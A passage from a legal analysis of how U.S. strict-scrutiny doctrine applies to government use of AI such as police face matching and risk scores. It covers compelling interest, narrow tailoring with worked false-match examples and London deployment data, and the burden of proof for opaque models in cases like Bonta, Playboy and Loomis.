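The result often depends on whether the court describes the aim as "public safety" or "finding this suspect". Fallon illustrates the problem with sexually explicit television. In his example, it severely harms one child in every 100,000 who watch it, and a daytime ban would cut that risk in half. Among 10 million children, 100 would suffer the harm without the ban and 50 with it. Protecting children from serious harm is plainly compelling, but it is less obvious that sparing 50 children out of 10 million justifies restricting what everyone else can watch. Fallon found no clear answer in the Supreme Court's cases, as of 2007, about which description to use.

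*Brown* partly answered this question four years later. The industry's rating system already kept most minors from buying the most violent video games, though about 20 percent of those under 17 could still buy them. The Court treated the state's interest as closing that gap, and said the government has no compelling interest in "each marginal percentage point" of progress toward its goal. A city that already identifies most robbery suspects from witnesses and ordinary video would therefore have to justify face matching by the additional suspects it expects to find.

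The federal Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993 requires courts to use the narrower description. The U.S. Supreme Court case *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006) concerned a small religious group that drank a tea containing an illegal hallucinogen as part of its worship. The government argued that the drug laws could not work with exceptions, but the Act required it to show a compelling interest in applying those laws to the particular people whose religion they burdened. Chief Justice Roberts pointed out that the drug laws already had an exception for Native American worship, a point that Oxford University Press (2013) highlights in its edited version of the opinion. The Court ruled unanimously for the group.

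The statute now binds only federal agencies. If federal agents ran a face-matching camera at the door of a mosque, and a court found that this substantially burdened worship, the agents would have to explain why they needed to scan those worshippers. "Preventing terrorism" would be too general a reason.

The reasons that agencies most often give for using AI look quite different at the two levels.

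| Reason | Broad version | Narrow version | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer safety | Protecting police on duty | Warning officers that an armed fugitive is in the crowd | No sign that he is there |
| Solving crimes | Enforcing the law | Finding the man who stabbed someone on Friday | Searches for minor offenses too |
| Fraud control | Protecting public money | Stopping a known ring that uses stolen identities | No estimate of the losses |
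| Speed | Saving staff time | Finding a kidnapped child within hours | Nothing urgent depends on the time saved |

Whether an interest is compelling depends on how the software is used. Speed is only a convenience if it helps a detective finish paperwork sooner, but it may be essential if a child's life depends on it. Enforcing the law sounds compelling in general, but not when the aim is to find someone who committed a minor theft.

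The government could also define its interest so narrowly that the program serves it by definition. New York tried this in *Simon & Schuster v. Crime Victims Board* (1991), a challenge to a law that diverted criminals' income from books about their crimes to the victims. The Supreme Court agreed that the state had a compelling interest in compensating victims. But the state board had defined its interest as keeping criminals from profiting from their stories before victims were paid, and the Court rejected this as circular because it restated what the law did. By the same reasoning, a police department can't claim a compelling interest in identifying everyone at a march.

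Colorado had more success with a narrow description of its interest when the Tenth Circuit heard *303 Creative v. Elenis*. The court accepted the state's interest in same-sex couples' dignity and access to the market as a reason to make a web designer create wedding sites for them (Flanders, 2025). It reasoned that other designers were no substitute because nobody else could offer her particular work. The Supreme Court reversed in 2023, but the case shows how much the outcome can depend on how a court defines what the government is trying to provide.

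Fallon calls the Supreme Court "astonishingly casual" about which interests it accepts as compelling, and he suspects that justices who doubt the importance of a right find compelling interests more easily. This supports the view that the government seldom fails at this step and that tailoring usually decides the case. Wolanek and Liu's count of religious-liberty cases also supports this view, because the government often lost on tailoring after the court had accepted its interest.

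The view is convincing for broad aims, since police can claim that almost any program serves public safety. It is less convincing when a court requires the government to show its actual purpose and a specific problem, which would rule out many routine uses of AI. Even an aim that passes easily affects the rest of the case, because the court will judge how well the program fits that aim. For example, if police say they are scanning to find one man, they will have trouble justifying any scanning they do after finding him.

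### Deference on national security

The government can more easily show a compelling interest when it says the danger is terrorism. *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) concerned a federal law against giving "material support" to foreign terrorist groups. The plaintiffs wanted to teach members of a Kurdish militant group, the PKK, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court said that applying the law to this teaching required more than intermediate scrutiny, though it did not call the test strict scrutiny. It upheld the law as applied, six to three.

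Everyone agreed that fighting terrorism was a compelling interest, but they disagreed about whether that interest extended to peaceful legal training. The majority accepted the government's judgment that such help could free up resources for violence and make the group look legitimate. It said conclusions in this area must often rest on informed judgment rather than concrete evidence. Justice Breyer dissented, saying the government had offered no specific evidence that this kind of teaching would help terrorists. A year later, in *Brown*, the Court refused to let California rely on its legislature's prediction about video games, in an opinion by Justice Scalia, who had joined the majority in the terrorism case.

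The Court was more deferential still in *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018). President Trump, who had called during his campaign for a ban on Muslims entering the country, restricted entry from several countries, most of which had Muslim majorities. The Court upheld the order five to four under rational-basis review, because officials could plausibly have wanted better information about travelers, and never asked whether the interest was compelling. Justice Sotomayor wrote in dissent that the security review behind the order was a cover for religious hostility, and compared the ruling to *Korematsu v. United States* (1944), which upheld the wartime exclusion of Japanese Americans from the West Coast.

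The case for deferring to officials is that judges lack intelligence training, the evidence may be secret, and a mistake could lead to many deaths. But secrecy makes it easier for officials to exaggerate. In *Korematsu*, the Supreme Court accepted the military's account of the danger. A federal judge vacated Fred Korematsu's conviction in 1983 after researchers found that government lawyers had withheld reports contradicting that account.

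Judges have more reason to defer to the government about a threat than about the AI tool used against it. An intelligence agency may know things about a terrorist group that it can't safely reveal, but it can usually show a judge how often its face-matching software is wrong without revealing those secrets. A city police department also has a weaker claim to deference than the federal officials in these two cases, which involved foreign affairs and immigration.

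### When a tool changes purpose

An agency that had a compelling reason to acquire a system may not have one for a later use of it. San Diego began installing streetlights with cameras and sensors in 2017, mainly to save energy and study traffic. The police later used the video to investigate crimes, including some connected with the 2020 protests.

A court applying strict scrutiny should examine the government's reason for the particular use of AI that burdened the person suing. *Ferguson v. City of Charleston* (2001), a Fourth Amendment case, is a useful guide. A public hospital in South Carolina tested pregnant patients for cocaine without their consent and gave positive results to the police. The hospital said its ultimate goal was to get the women into treatment. The Supreme Court looked instead at the immediate purpose, which was to gather evidence for the police, and ruled that the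 hospital could not rely on its medical role to justify the searches.

The same approach would apply to driver's license photographs. A state may have a strong interest in using face matching to catch people who apply for licenses under several names. If the police then use those photographs to identify marchers, the interest in preventing license fraud does not justify the search. The police need a separate reason, such as finding someone who attacked a bystander, and must have had it before running the search.

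The government can't use a lucky result to show a compelling interest after the fact. If officers scan a march for people who spray-painted a bank and happen to find a murder suspect, they can't justify the scan by saying they were looking for a murderer.

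## Narrow tailoring, measured in people scanned and people flagged

Once the government proves a compelling interest, it must show that its program is narrowly tailored to that interest. For a face-matching system, this depends largely on how many people it scans, how many it wrongly flags and how many wanted people it finds. Police can often reduce wrong flags by changing one setting, but they can scan fewer people only by running the cameras in fewer places or for less time.

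### Four questions about fit

Narrow tailoring covers four questions that judges do not always separate: whether the measure works, whether it burdens people it doesn't need to (is overinclusive), whether it misses people it should reach (is underinclusive), and whether something less burdensome would work as well. The answers can differ for the same program. Cameras at a stadium's gates might find every wanted person who comes to a game but also scan 40,000 fans, when the police could have arrested most of those wanted people at home.

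Only some tests require the government to use the least restrictive means.

| Type of claim | Must the government use the least restrictive means? |
|---|---|
| Limit on speech because of its content | Yes |
| Federal burden on religion | Yes, under the Religious Freedom Restoration Act |
| Classification by race | Not every conceivable alternative, but it must seriously consider race-neutral ones |
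| Forced disclosure of associations | No, but the demand must be narrowly tailored |
| Content-neutral rule affecting speech | No, but the rule must not burden substantially more speech than necessary |
| Fourth Amendment search | No |

The U.S. Supreme Court decided *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group, Inc.* on this rule in 2000. Cable companies scrambled sexual channels imperfectly, so children in homes that did not subscribe could sometimes see or hear them. Congress responded by limiting such channels to the hours between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., according to *United States v. Playboy Entertainment Group*, from the Free Speech Center at MTSU. Companies could avoid the limit only by blocking the signal completely, which few could do reliably. But the same law let any household ask its cable company to block a channel.

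Very few households had asked for blocking, and the government took this as proof that blocking on request did not work. The Court answered that the government had to prove that claim, and that the low number of requests might mean only that few parents had a problem or knew about the option. It struck the limit down by five votes to four. Justice Breyer argued in dissent that blocking on request was less effective than the limit because it would do nothing for children whose parents never asked.

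Under *Playboy*, people who challenge an AI system need only point to a plausible alternative, and the government must then prove that the alternative would not work. A police chief who says that officers carrying photographs could never find a suspect in a crowd would need evidence, such as a record that officers had tried and failed.

### Collecting names in bulk: *AFP v. Bonta*

The closest precedent for bulk collection is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021). Charities that ask Californians for money must register with the state's attorney general, and about 60,000 renew their registration each year. The state required nearly all of them to file Schedule B, a confidential tax form with the names and addresses of their major donors, usually those who gave more than $5,000 in a year. It said the forms helped it catch fraud. Two conservative charities,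 the Americans for Prosperity Foundation and the Thomas More Law Center, refused to name their donors because they said the donors would face threats.

The state's own witnesses did much to weaken its case. In its 2016 trial ruling in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Kamala Harris*, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California recounted a supervising auditor's testimony that only five of about 540 investigations over ten years had used a Schedule B. Even in those five, investigators could not recall whether they had the complete form before they started. The auditor had also found wrongdoing at charities whose forms were missing. The state had accidentally posted 1,778 confidential forms on its website, including one that named hundreds of donors to a Planned Parenthood group.

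The Supreme Court ruled six to three that the requirement was unconstitutional for every charity. Chief Justice Roberts agreed that preventing fraud was important but found a "dramatic mismatch" between that aim and collecting donors' names from tens of thousands of charities. If the state suspected a charity, it could get the same information with a subpoena or an audit letter. The state replied that these were slower and could tip off a dishonest charity, but its investigators routinely sent audit letters early. The state had not considered the alternatives, and Roberts quoted one explanation from the record: "I see no reason to change what we've been doing." He concluded that the state mostly wanted the forms for its own convenience.

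Police who identify everyone at a march in case the names prove useful later are doing much the same thing, though they have one argument that California lacked. California could ask a charity for its form later, but the police cannot go back and ask a crowd who was in it. The nearest equivalent is to record ordinary video and run a face search only if someone reports a crime. That would often be enough to solve the crime, but it would not catch a fugitive before he leaves the march. *Bonta* is therefore a stronger precedent against building a record of who attends marches than against looking for a particular person whom the police expect to be there.

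The six justices in the majority agreed that the disclosure requirement had to be narrowly tailored, but they split over the level of review. Roberts, Kavanaugh and Barrett would apply exacting scrutiny to all forced disclosure of associations, while Thomas would apply strict scrutiny. Alito and Gorsuch declined to choose because the requirement failed both tests. Because only three endorsed exacting scrutiny for every such case, people challenging a new kind of disclosure can still argue for strict scrutiny.

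Justice Sotomayor, joined by Justices Breyer and Kagan, would have required the charities to show first that disclosure to state officials exposed their donors to reprisals. The heavier that burden, the closer the fit the state would then have to show. She doubted that giving to a Little League or a county horticultural society becomes less attractive because a few state employees will see the donor's name. She also read the evidence differently, since one official had testified to using the forms "all the time" and others described charities that destroyed or fabricated records once they learned of an investigation.

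The two sides were partly answering different questions about the evidence. Sotomayor asked whether investigators used the forms, while Roberts asked whether having them before an investigation began had ever helped. Roberts's question is the better one for bulk collection, since the state could get a form once it had a suspect. For the same reason, a city that wants to justify scanning everyone would have to show how many arrests it could not have made without doing so, not just how many followed alerts.

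Sotomayor's argument about the burden is harder to answer. Many donors like public recognition, and many people in a shopping street probably do not mind a camera. The majority considered the willing donors irrelevant because the demand also reached every donor who had a reason to stay anonymous. That reasoning applies better to cameras at a march or a mosque than to cameras in a shopping street, where few people have any association to hide.

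### A crowd of 50,000

An example with invented figures shows what a threshold can and cannot change. Suppose 50,000 people walk past cameras on their way into a festival, and 20 of them are on a watchlist of people the police want to arrest. The hit rate is the share of those 20 that the system flags, and the false-match rate is the share of the other 49,980 that it flags by mistake. NIST, the federal agency that tests face-matching software, measures errors in much the same way but reports misses instead of hits (NIST 2021).

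| | Lower threshold | Higher threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 90% | 80% |
| False-match rate | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| Wanted people flagged | 18 | 16 |
| Wanted people missed | 2 | 4 |
| Others wrongly flagged | About 50 | About 5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | About 26% | About 76% |
| People scanned | 50,000 | 50,000 |

At the lower threshold, the system wrongly flags only one passerby in a thousand, yet nearly three in four of the people officers stop have been misidentified. The rate is this high because the crowd contains about 2,500 other people for every wanted one. If only two wanted people had come, the system would still wrongly flag about 50 others. The same arithmetic applies to crime forecasts, which can have very low hit rates.

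Raising the threshold spares about 45 people a wrongful stop but misses two more wanted people. The police still scan just as many people, so they scan about 3,100 for each wanted person they find, up from about 2,800.

Whether the program is narrowly tailored may therefore depend on whether the court counts a scan as a burden. A program that finds 16 fugitives and mistakenly stops five people out of 50,000 looks very well tailored if the court counts only wrong flags, but if scans also count, it burdens nearly 50,000 people to find 16. *Bonta* supports counting the scans, because the Court objected to the collection itself and not just to what officials did with the names. The comparison is weaker when the system deletes each nonmatch within seconds, since California kept the forms and they were tied to names.

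The police can reduce scans only by running the cameras for less time or in fewer places. Suppose they have good reason to expect 15 of the 20 wanted people at the north gate, which 10,000 people will use. Scanning only there, at the lower threshold, would find 13 or 14 of the 15 and wrongly flag about 10 people. The police would scan about 740 people for each wanted person they found. Federal immigration officers use the face-matching app Mobile Fortify by pointing a phone at one person. An officer who does this scans fewer people still but has to choose whom to scan.

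### What police cameras have recorded

Real false-match rates can be far lower than the ones in the example. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) logs each time London's main police force, the Met, set up live facial recognition cameras. From January 6 to October 16, the cameras scanned about 4.65 million faces and produced about 2,880 alerts. The Met confirmed 17 of those as false, or roughly one for every 270,000 faces, compared with one for every 10,000 at the higher threshold in the example.

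The Met achieved this with a long watchlist, usually of 17,000 to 18,700 people. That works out to around 80 billion comparisons and, by the Met's count, about one false match for every five billion.

A deployment at Oxford Circus, a busy shopping area, was almost the same size as the invented crowd. The cameras scanned 50,465 faces there on July 23 and produced 12 alerts, none of which the Met recorded as false. Officers made four arrests, and seven of the alerts led to no action.

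Results elsewhere vary. Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and got 61 alerts, all correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. The British Transport Police scanned more than 330,000 faces at London stations and got no correct alerts, according to *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026) by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch.

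| Deployment | Faces scanned | Alerts | Confirmed false |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, January 6 to October 16, 2026 | About 4.65 million | About 2,880 | 17 |
| Oxford Circus alone, July 23, 2026 | 50,465 | 12 | 0 |
| Sussex, reported in January 2026 | 180,000 | 61 | 0 |
| London train stations, reported in June 2026 | More than 330,000 | 1 | 1 |

A program with results like the station pilot's would probably fail the first part of narrow tailoring in an American court, because it scanned hundreds of thousands of people and found nobody. The watchlist may be at fault, since a camera cannot find wanted people who never pass it, but a judge would not need to know the cause to find that the program fails this part.

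The London figures are much more favorable to the police, but they have gaps. The number of faces is an estimate, and someone who walks past twice may be counted twice. Officers decide whether an alert was correct, and they recorded roughly 50 alerts as true without confirming them. Most importantly, the log omits misses. If 100 people on the watchlist walked through Oxford Circus that day, the system found about 12 percent of them, and if only 12 did, it found them all. A force could estimate its hit rate by adding volunteers to the watchlist and having them walk past the cameras. Without such a test, a low false-match rate might just reflect a high threshold. In a fingerprint evaluation, NIST likewise calls a single figure such as a hit rate inadequate.

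False alerts may also fall unevenly across racial groups. In the year to September 2025, the Met scanned more than three million faces and recorded 10 false alerts, eight of them for Black people, according to BBC News' *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'*. The Met said the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on what share of the people scanned were Black. If half were, and errors were equally likely for everyone, at least eight of the 10 false alerts would be for Black people about one time in 18. If 40 percent were, this would happen about one time in 80. Ten false alerts are too few to prove bias, but the imbalance is a good reason to run a larger test.

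The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests over the same year, and that more than a quarter of these were of people involved in violence against women and girls. That is good evidence that the system finds wanted people. Big Brother Watch (2025) responded that the cameras had scanned more than three million people and disputed that the police were mainly catching serious wanted criminals. Neither side's figures show how many of the 962 arrests the police would have made without the cameras.

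Courts cannot answer that question from laboratory tests either. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a company that sells face-matching software, announced in August that it had ranked first in most categories of NIST's latest tests, including searches of a gallery of 12 million people. It said its errors in identifying visa photographs at borders had fallen by more than 40 percent since its 2025 entry. A ranking does not give the error rate, and a mugshot or visa photograph is easier to match than a face under a hat brim in a moving crowd. Before relying on such results, a court should ask for tests at the threshold, camera angle and watchlist size that the police use.

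If American police reach error rates like London's, false alerts will become a weak argument against scanning crowds. At the Met's 2026 rate, scanning crowds of 50,000 would produce about one false alert every five or six events. A challenger would then have to rely mostly on the number of people scanned, which better accuracy cannot reduce.

### How effective an alternative must be

We can use a simple rule to decide whether a less burdensome method is good enough. The government lists every way of pursuing the aim and scores each for its usefulness, U, and its burden, B. A method qualifies if its usefulness is within some margin, ε, of the best available, so that U ≥ U(best) − ε. The government must use the qualifying method with the smallest burden. In the festival example, we can measure usefulness by the number of wanted people found, and assume that the police could find 10 of the 20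 beforehand by visiting their known addresses.

| Method (all figures invented) | Wanted people found | Others wrongly flagged | People scanned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan every gate, lower threshold | 18 | About 50 | 50,000 |
| Scan every gate, higher threshold | 16 | About 5 | 50,000 |
| Scan the north gate, lower threshold | 13 or 14 | About 10 | 10,000 |
| Visit known addresses | 10 | Few or none | 0 |

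If ε is zero, only the most intrusive method qualifies. If it is two people, the police must raise the threshold, and if it is eight, they must not use the cameras at all. The law has to set ε, because it represents how many wanted people the public should be willing to miss in order to spare everyone else, which can't be determined from statistics.

Being scanned and being wrongly flagged are also separate burdens. Scanning only the north gate wrongly flags about five more people than scanning every gate at the higher threshold, but it scans 40,000 fewer. It is less burdensome only if one wrongful flag counts for less than about 8,000 scans. Courts that apply proportionality, the test used in Europe and elsewhere, weigh such burdens openly, but American judges rarely describe their reasoning that way.

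The Supreme Court's usual wording puts ε near zero. *Reno v. ACLU* (1997) described a less restrictive alternative as one "at least as effective" as the challenged law. Read literally, that standard lets the government easily reject nearly any narrower method, since scanning everyone will nearly always find at least one person the narrower method would miss. The least-restrictive-means rule, supposedly the most demanding form of tailoring, would then protect nobody from a dragnet that is slightly more effective than the alternatives.

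In practice, the Court has not required a less restrictive alternative to work perfectly. The *Playboy* majority held that the government could not dismiss blocking on request just because it might be inconvenient or sometimes fail. Under *Bonta*, an alternative can fall further short. The government need not use the least restrictive means, but the test is whether a program's scope is in proportion to the interest it serves. A program that scans 50,000 people to find two more than a much narrower one could fail that test. Challengers would therefore do well to argue that scanning everyone is overinclusive, not only that another method is equally effective.

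The result can also depend on what is measured. If officers spend ten minutes resolving each wrong flag, 50 wrong flags take more than eight hours of police time. A department short of officers might therefore catch more people overall at the higher threshold, which would make the less burdensome setting the more effective one too.

Civil rights statutes have produced a wider range of answers. In employment, lending and housing, a neutral practice that disadvantages one group can be illegal if the defendant could have used a less discriminatory alternative. *Algorithmic UDAP* (2025) notes that courts and regulators have asked for an alternative that is "equally effective", "approximately equally effective" or able to "serve the same purpose". The Department of Housing and Urban Development rejected the "equally effective" standard in 2013 and again in 2023, and asked only that evidence support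 the alternative. These statutes do not apply strict scrutiny, but they show that lawmakers can choose a more generous ε than the Constitution seems to require.

### Searching for a less burdensome model

Computer scientists have studied this kind of search among models that score people, such as loan applicants or prisoners. Many such models can be about equally accurate overall and still disagree about individuals. The set of all models whose error is within ε of the lowest is called a Rashomon set, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. *The Legal Duty to Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2024) argues that, with some effort, a developer can almost certainly find a model that is just as accurate as its first one and less discriminatory.

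Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2024), in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, tested a simple way of doing this. They trained many models of the same kind, each on a different random sample of the data, and picked the one with the smallest gap between groups. On a dataset used to predict income, the best of 100 decision trees had a gap about 4.5 percentage points smaller than the average tree, with no reliable change in usefulness. For another kind of model, the gap shrank by about one point and usefulness rose slightly. On a smaller dataset about credit, the method produced no reliable improvement.

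Laufer and colleagues also proved that finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it efficiently in every case. But they showed that a developer with full information about the population can efficiently get very close to the best model, which weakens any argument that NP-hardness excuses an agency from searching. If the law ignores improvements smaller than some minimum (another use of ε), a challenger could not defeat a model that close to the best by presenting a slightly better one.

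The agency also needs to know when it can stop searching. *Statistical Guarantees in the Search for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (Hays, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) presents a procedure that estimates how much training one more model is likely to help and stops when the expected gain is too small to justify training another. In the paper's tests on credit and housing data, each new model after about the sixtieth reduced the gap by only hundredths of a percent. An agency that trained only one model would have trouble calling that a serious search. The guarantee covers only repeated runs of the same training procedure, so different data or a different kind of model might still have done better.

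A challenger may have a harder time searching. *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints* (2025) notes that straightforward methods require the model or much of its training data, which the agency usually controls. *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination* (2025) says that investigators lack efficient ways to find equally accurate, less biased models. This is consistent with the more hopeful result from Laufer and colleagues, because real investigators lack full information about the population.

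Courts should also be wary of alternatives that look perfect on old data. By memorizing the answers, a consultant's system could flag exactly the 20 wanted people in last month's festival video, yet be useless at the next festival. Laufer and colleagues show that one can nearly always build a model that beats the original on existing data. They therefore propose asking whether an alternative can reasonably be expected to work on new people, which requires judgment as well as measurement.

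Sometimes the agency can use disagreement among models to decide individual cases. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) examines RisCanvi, a system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate whether inmates will reoffend. The paper uses records of about 17,500 releases to build a set of similarly accurate models, and proposes giving each inmate the lowest risk that any of them assigns. This rule suits strict scrutiny because the government will struggle to explain why flagging an inmate was necessary if a similarly accurate model would not have flagged him. The models in the study agreed more often than in the theoretical worst case, so the rule might change fewer decisions than critics of these systems expect.

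Most of this research measures burden as a gap between groups, which makes it more useful for discrimination claims than for claims about speech or association. At a march, every model in the set would scan the same crowd. Comparing only models could reduce wrong flags and spread them more evenly across groups, but it would leave out the option of not scanning. The comparison therefore has to include methods without AI, such as visiting known addresses, giving photographs to officers at the gates or searching recorded video after someone reports a crime.

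*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) describes a statistical test for whether a less discriminatory alternative exists. The test assumes that none exists unless the data show otherwise, which suits a lawsuit in which the challenger bears the burden of proof. Under strict scrutiny, the government must instead prove that no alternative would work. With only a few hundred cases, the test could easily miss a better model, and an agency should not win just because it had too little data to find one.

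## Meeting the burden of proof with an opaque model

When nobody can explain how a model reached a result, the party that has to prove something about the model is usually at a disadvantage. In a strict scrutiny case, the challenger must first show that the government burdened a right. The burden then shifts to the government, which must prove a compelling interest and narrow tailoring. A model's opacity can therefore cause the challenger to fail at the first step or the government to fail at the second.

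### Who must prove what, and when

A protester who faces a long interview at every airport may suspect that her posts have raised her risk score. If she cannot find out how the agency calculated the score, she may be unable to connect the interviews to her speech, in which case the government will never have to justify them. Her lawyers could demand documents and testimony in discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial, but usually only after a judge has let the case proceed. The unions in *UAW v. State Department* reached that stage in October 2026, but someone who has only a suspicion may not.

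Once a challenger has shown a burden, missing evidence counts against the government rather than the challenger. *Ashcroft v. American Civil Liberties Union* (2004) concerned a federal law that set a $50,000 fine and up to six months in prison for knowingly posting material harmful to minors on the web for profit. Sites could avoid liability by checking visitors' ages, such as by asking for a credit card. The challengers argued that filtering software at home would protect children while burdening adults less. Neither side had presented evidence of how often filters blocked too much or too little.

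The US Supreme Court voted five to four to keep the law on hold, because the government had to fill that gap. As in *Playboy*, the government had to prove that the alternative, filters, would work less well, and showing that filters had flaws was not enough. A commission created by Congress had also scored two kinds of filter higher for effectiveness (7.4 and 6.5) than two kinds of age check (5.9 and 5.5), which weakened the government's case.

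A judge had issued a preliminary injunction against the law, an order that suspends a law or program until trial. Someone who asks for one must normally show that she is likely to win. The Court held that if the government would have to disprove a proposed alternative at trial, the challengers count as likely to win unless the government shows that the alternative is less effective than the law.

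Two years later, the Court applied the same approach to the government's interest in *Gonzales v. O Centro Espirita Beneficente Uniao do Vegetal*, the case about the hallucinogenic tea. The trial judge had found the evidence about the tea's health risks evenly balanced, and the government argued that a tie should defeat an injunction request. The Court disagreed because the government would lose a tie at trial. Dorf (2006), in *The Supreme Court’s Unanimous Decision Recognizing a Religious Right*, considers this allocation of the burden crucial to the ruling.

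A city that bought face-matching software without measuring its errors would be in a similar position. If marchers proposed a less burdensome method, the city might need evidence against that method within weeks of the lawsuit. The rule does not guarantee challengers an early win, and the emergency motion in *Hilton v. Mullin* failed. Challengers must still show a likely burden on a right, a point the government had conceded in *O Centro*, and usually that waiting for trial would cause them irreparable harm.

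Evidence about software also goes out of date. By the time *Ashcroft* reached the Supreme Court, the trial judge's findings were more than five years old, and the number of internet hosts had risen from 36.7 million to 233.1 million. The Court sent the case back partly so that both sides could update the facts. A vendor may change a face-matching program several times in five years, so a city should have to prove the accuracy of the version it runs.

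### Four sources of opacity

What a court can do about an opaque model depends on why it is opaque.

| Source | Example | Possible cure | What may remain hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | A vendor won't reveal how its program weighs answers | A court order that lets the challenger's experts examine the program in confidence | The program's workings, from everyone else |
| State secrets | An intelligence agency won't say whom it watches | Private review by the judge, or an unclassified summary | Possibly everything, if the judge upholds the claim of secrecy |
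| Complexity | Engineers have the whole model but can't say why it gave a score | Systematic testing, or a simpler model | The reasons for a particular score |
| Missing records | Nobody kept the photograph an officer searched with | Automatic logs of future searches | What happened in past searches |

A system can be opaque for several of these reasons at once, and fixing one may not help with the others. The source code of a modern face-matching program mostly describes how to do the arithmetic, while the program's behavior depends on millions of numbers it learned from training photographs, so letting an expert read the code removes the secrecy but not the complexity. But a benefits formula such as the one in *K.W. v. Armstrong* may be simple enough that disclosing it solves most of the problem.

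The state secrets privilege is the main exception to the rule that missing evidence hurts the government. In *Wikimedia Foundation v. NSA* (2021), the foundation that runs Wikipedia challenged the National Security Agency's interception of internet traffic. The Fourth Circuit found enough evidence for a trial on standing but ended the lawsuit because the government could not defend itself without revealing secrets. The privilege belongs to the federal government, so a city police department can't claim it on its own.

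Missing records can also help the government when it does not bear the burden of proof. In an older drunk-driving case from New Jersey, the state could not supply data from a breath-testing machine because each recalibration erased it, and the conviction stood. Under strict scrutiny, missing records should hurt the government, because an agency that erased its search logs would have to prove narrow tailoring without them.

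### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

Courts have mostly reviewed secret or complex scoring under due process, and none of the four leading cases discussed here applied strict scrutiny. In the first case, Houston's school district rated teachers partly by how much their students' test scores had improved compared with the statewide average. A private company, SAS, calculated these ratings with software that it kept secret even from the district. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

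In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the teachers' union claimed that the district was denying its members procedural due process, the right to notice and a fair chance to contest a decision. A federal court in Texas applied a rule that a school must explain a dismissal in enough detail for the teacher to show any error. The court relied heavily on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over drug tests. The controllers won because their urine samples no longer existed and could not be retested.

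The Houston teachers could not check their scores either. Their expert could not reproduce the scores, even with far more access than a teacher would get, and the district did not audit them. The district also told teachers that correcting one person's data would mean paying to rerun the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores.

The court refused to dismiss the due process claim before trial, but it did not order SAS to reveal its software. When an agency bases such decisions on algorithms too secret to satisfy due process, the court wrote, the remedy is "to overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact".

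The same secret scores passed rational-basis review. The teachers argued that the scores were unstable and biased against teachers of certain kinds of classes, but one of their experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with a teacher's effect on test results. The court ruled for the district on that claim and on two others.

The district settled the remaining claim before trial, agreeing to stop using the system and to pay $237,000 in legal fees, according to American School & University's *Houston district agrees not to use teacher evaluation method* (2017). The American Federation of Teachers, the national union, said the district had no contractor able or willing to meet the standards the court had set.

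Wisconsin's highest court was more willing to accept a secret score. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The sentencing judge received a report with scores from COMPAS, a program that estimates how likely people are to reoffend. COMPAS rated Loomis as high risk, and the judge mentioned the scores when ruling out probation. The company that made COMPAS would not say how the program weighed the information about him.

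In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court applied the due process right to be sentenced on accurate information and refused to order a new sentencing hearing. It reasoned that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers about his criminal record and argue that other facts showed the score was wrong. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence and said it would have been the same without the scores. All seven justices agreed on the result.

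The court did restrict how judges may use COMPAS. They may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and a score may not be the deciding factor in whether a person can safely remain in the community. The report must also warn the judge of four things:

- The company keeps its method secret.
- Nobody has yet tested the program on Wisconsin's population.
- Some studies suggest that the program may disproportionately rate minority offenders as high risk.
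- The program needs constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.

The warnings seem a weak remedy, because a judge who learns that a score may be wrong still doesn't know how wrong it is or in which direction. The limits on use help more, though it is hard to know whether a judge who has seen a high score can keep it from affecting the sentence. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) notes that the program's developer said he did not design it for sentencing.

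The Texas and Wisconsin rulings are more consistent than their results suggest. Loomis could check the information about himself, but a Houston teacher's score also depended on test results from other teachers' classes. The Wisconsin court treated his score as one factor among several, while Houston had made low scores a reason not to renew a teacher's contract.

Loomis also shows that the burden of proof depends on which claim a defendant brings. The defendant raised a due process objection, not an equal protection one, to COMPAS taking his sex into account. The court therefore required him to prove by clear and convincing evidence that the judge had actually relied on his sex. If he had brought an equal protection claim and shown that the state classified him by sex, the state would have had to justify the classification under intermediate scrutiny.

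### Facial recognition evidence in New Jersey

New Jersey courts have considered what prosecutors must disclose about a facial recognition search. A man had robbed a store in West New York, New Jersey, of $8,950 at gunpoint. A state intelligence center found no match for a still from the security video. Detectives then sent the footage to the New York police, where a detective picked another still, ran a search and offered Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two store employees chose his picture from a set of photographs. Arteaga said he had never even been to New Jersey, according to Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024).

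In *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023), defense lawyers asked for 13 items, including the facial recognition software's source code and error rates, any edited versions of the still image and the full list of candidate matches. Prosecutors supplied two. An appeals court ordered them to supply the other 11, relying on due process, including the rule from *Brady v. Maryland* (1963) that prosecutors must disclose evidence favorable to the defense.

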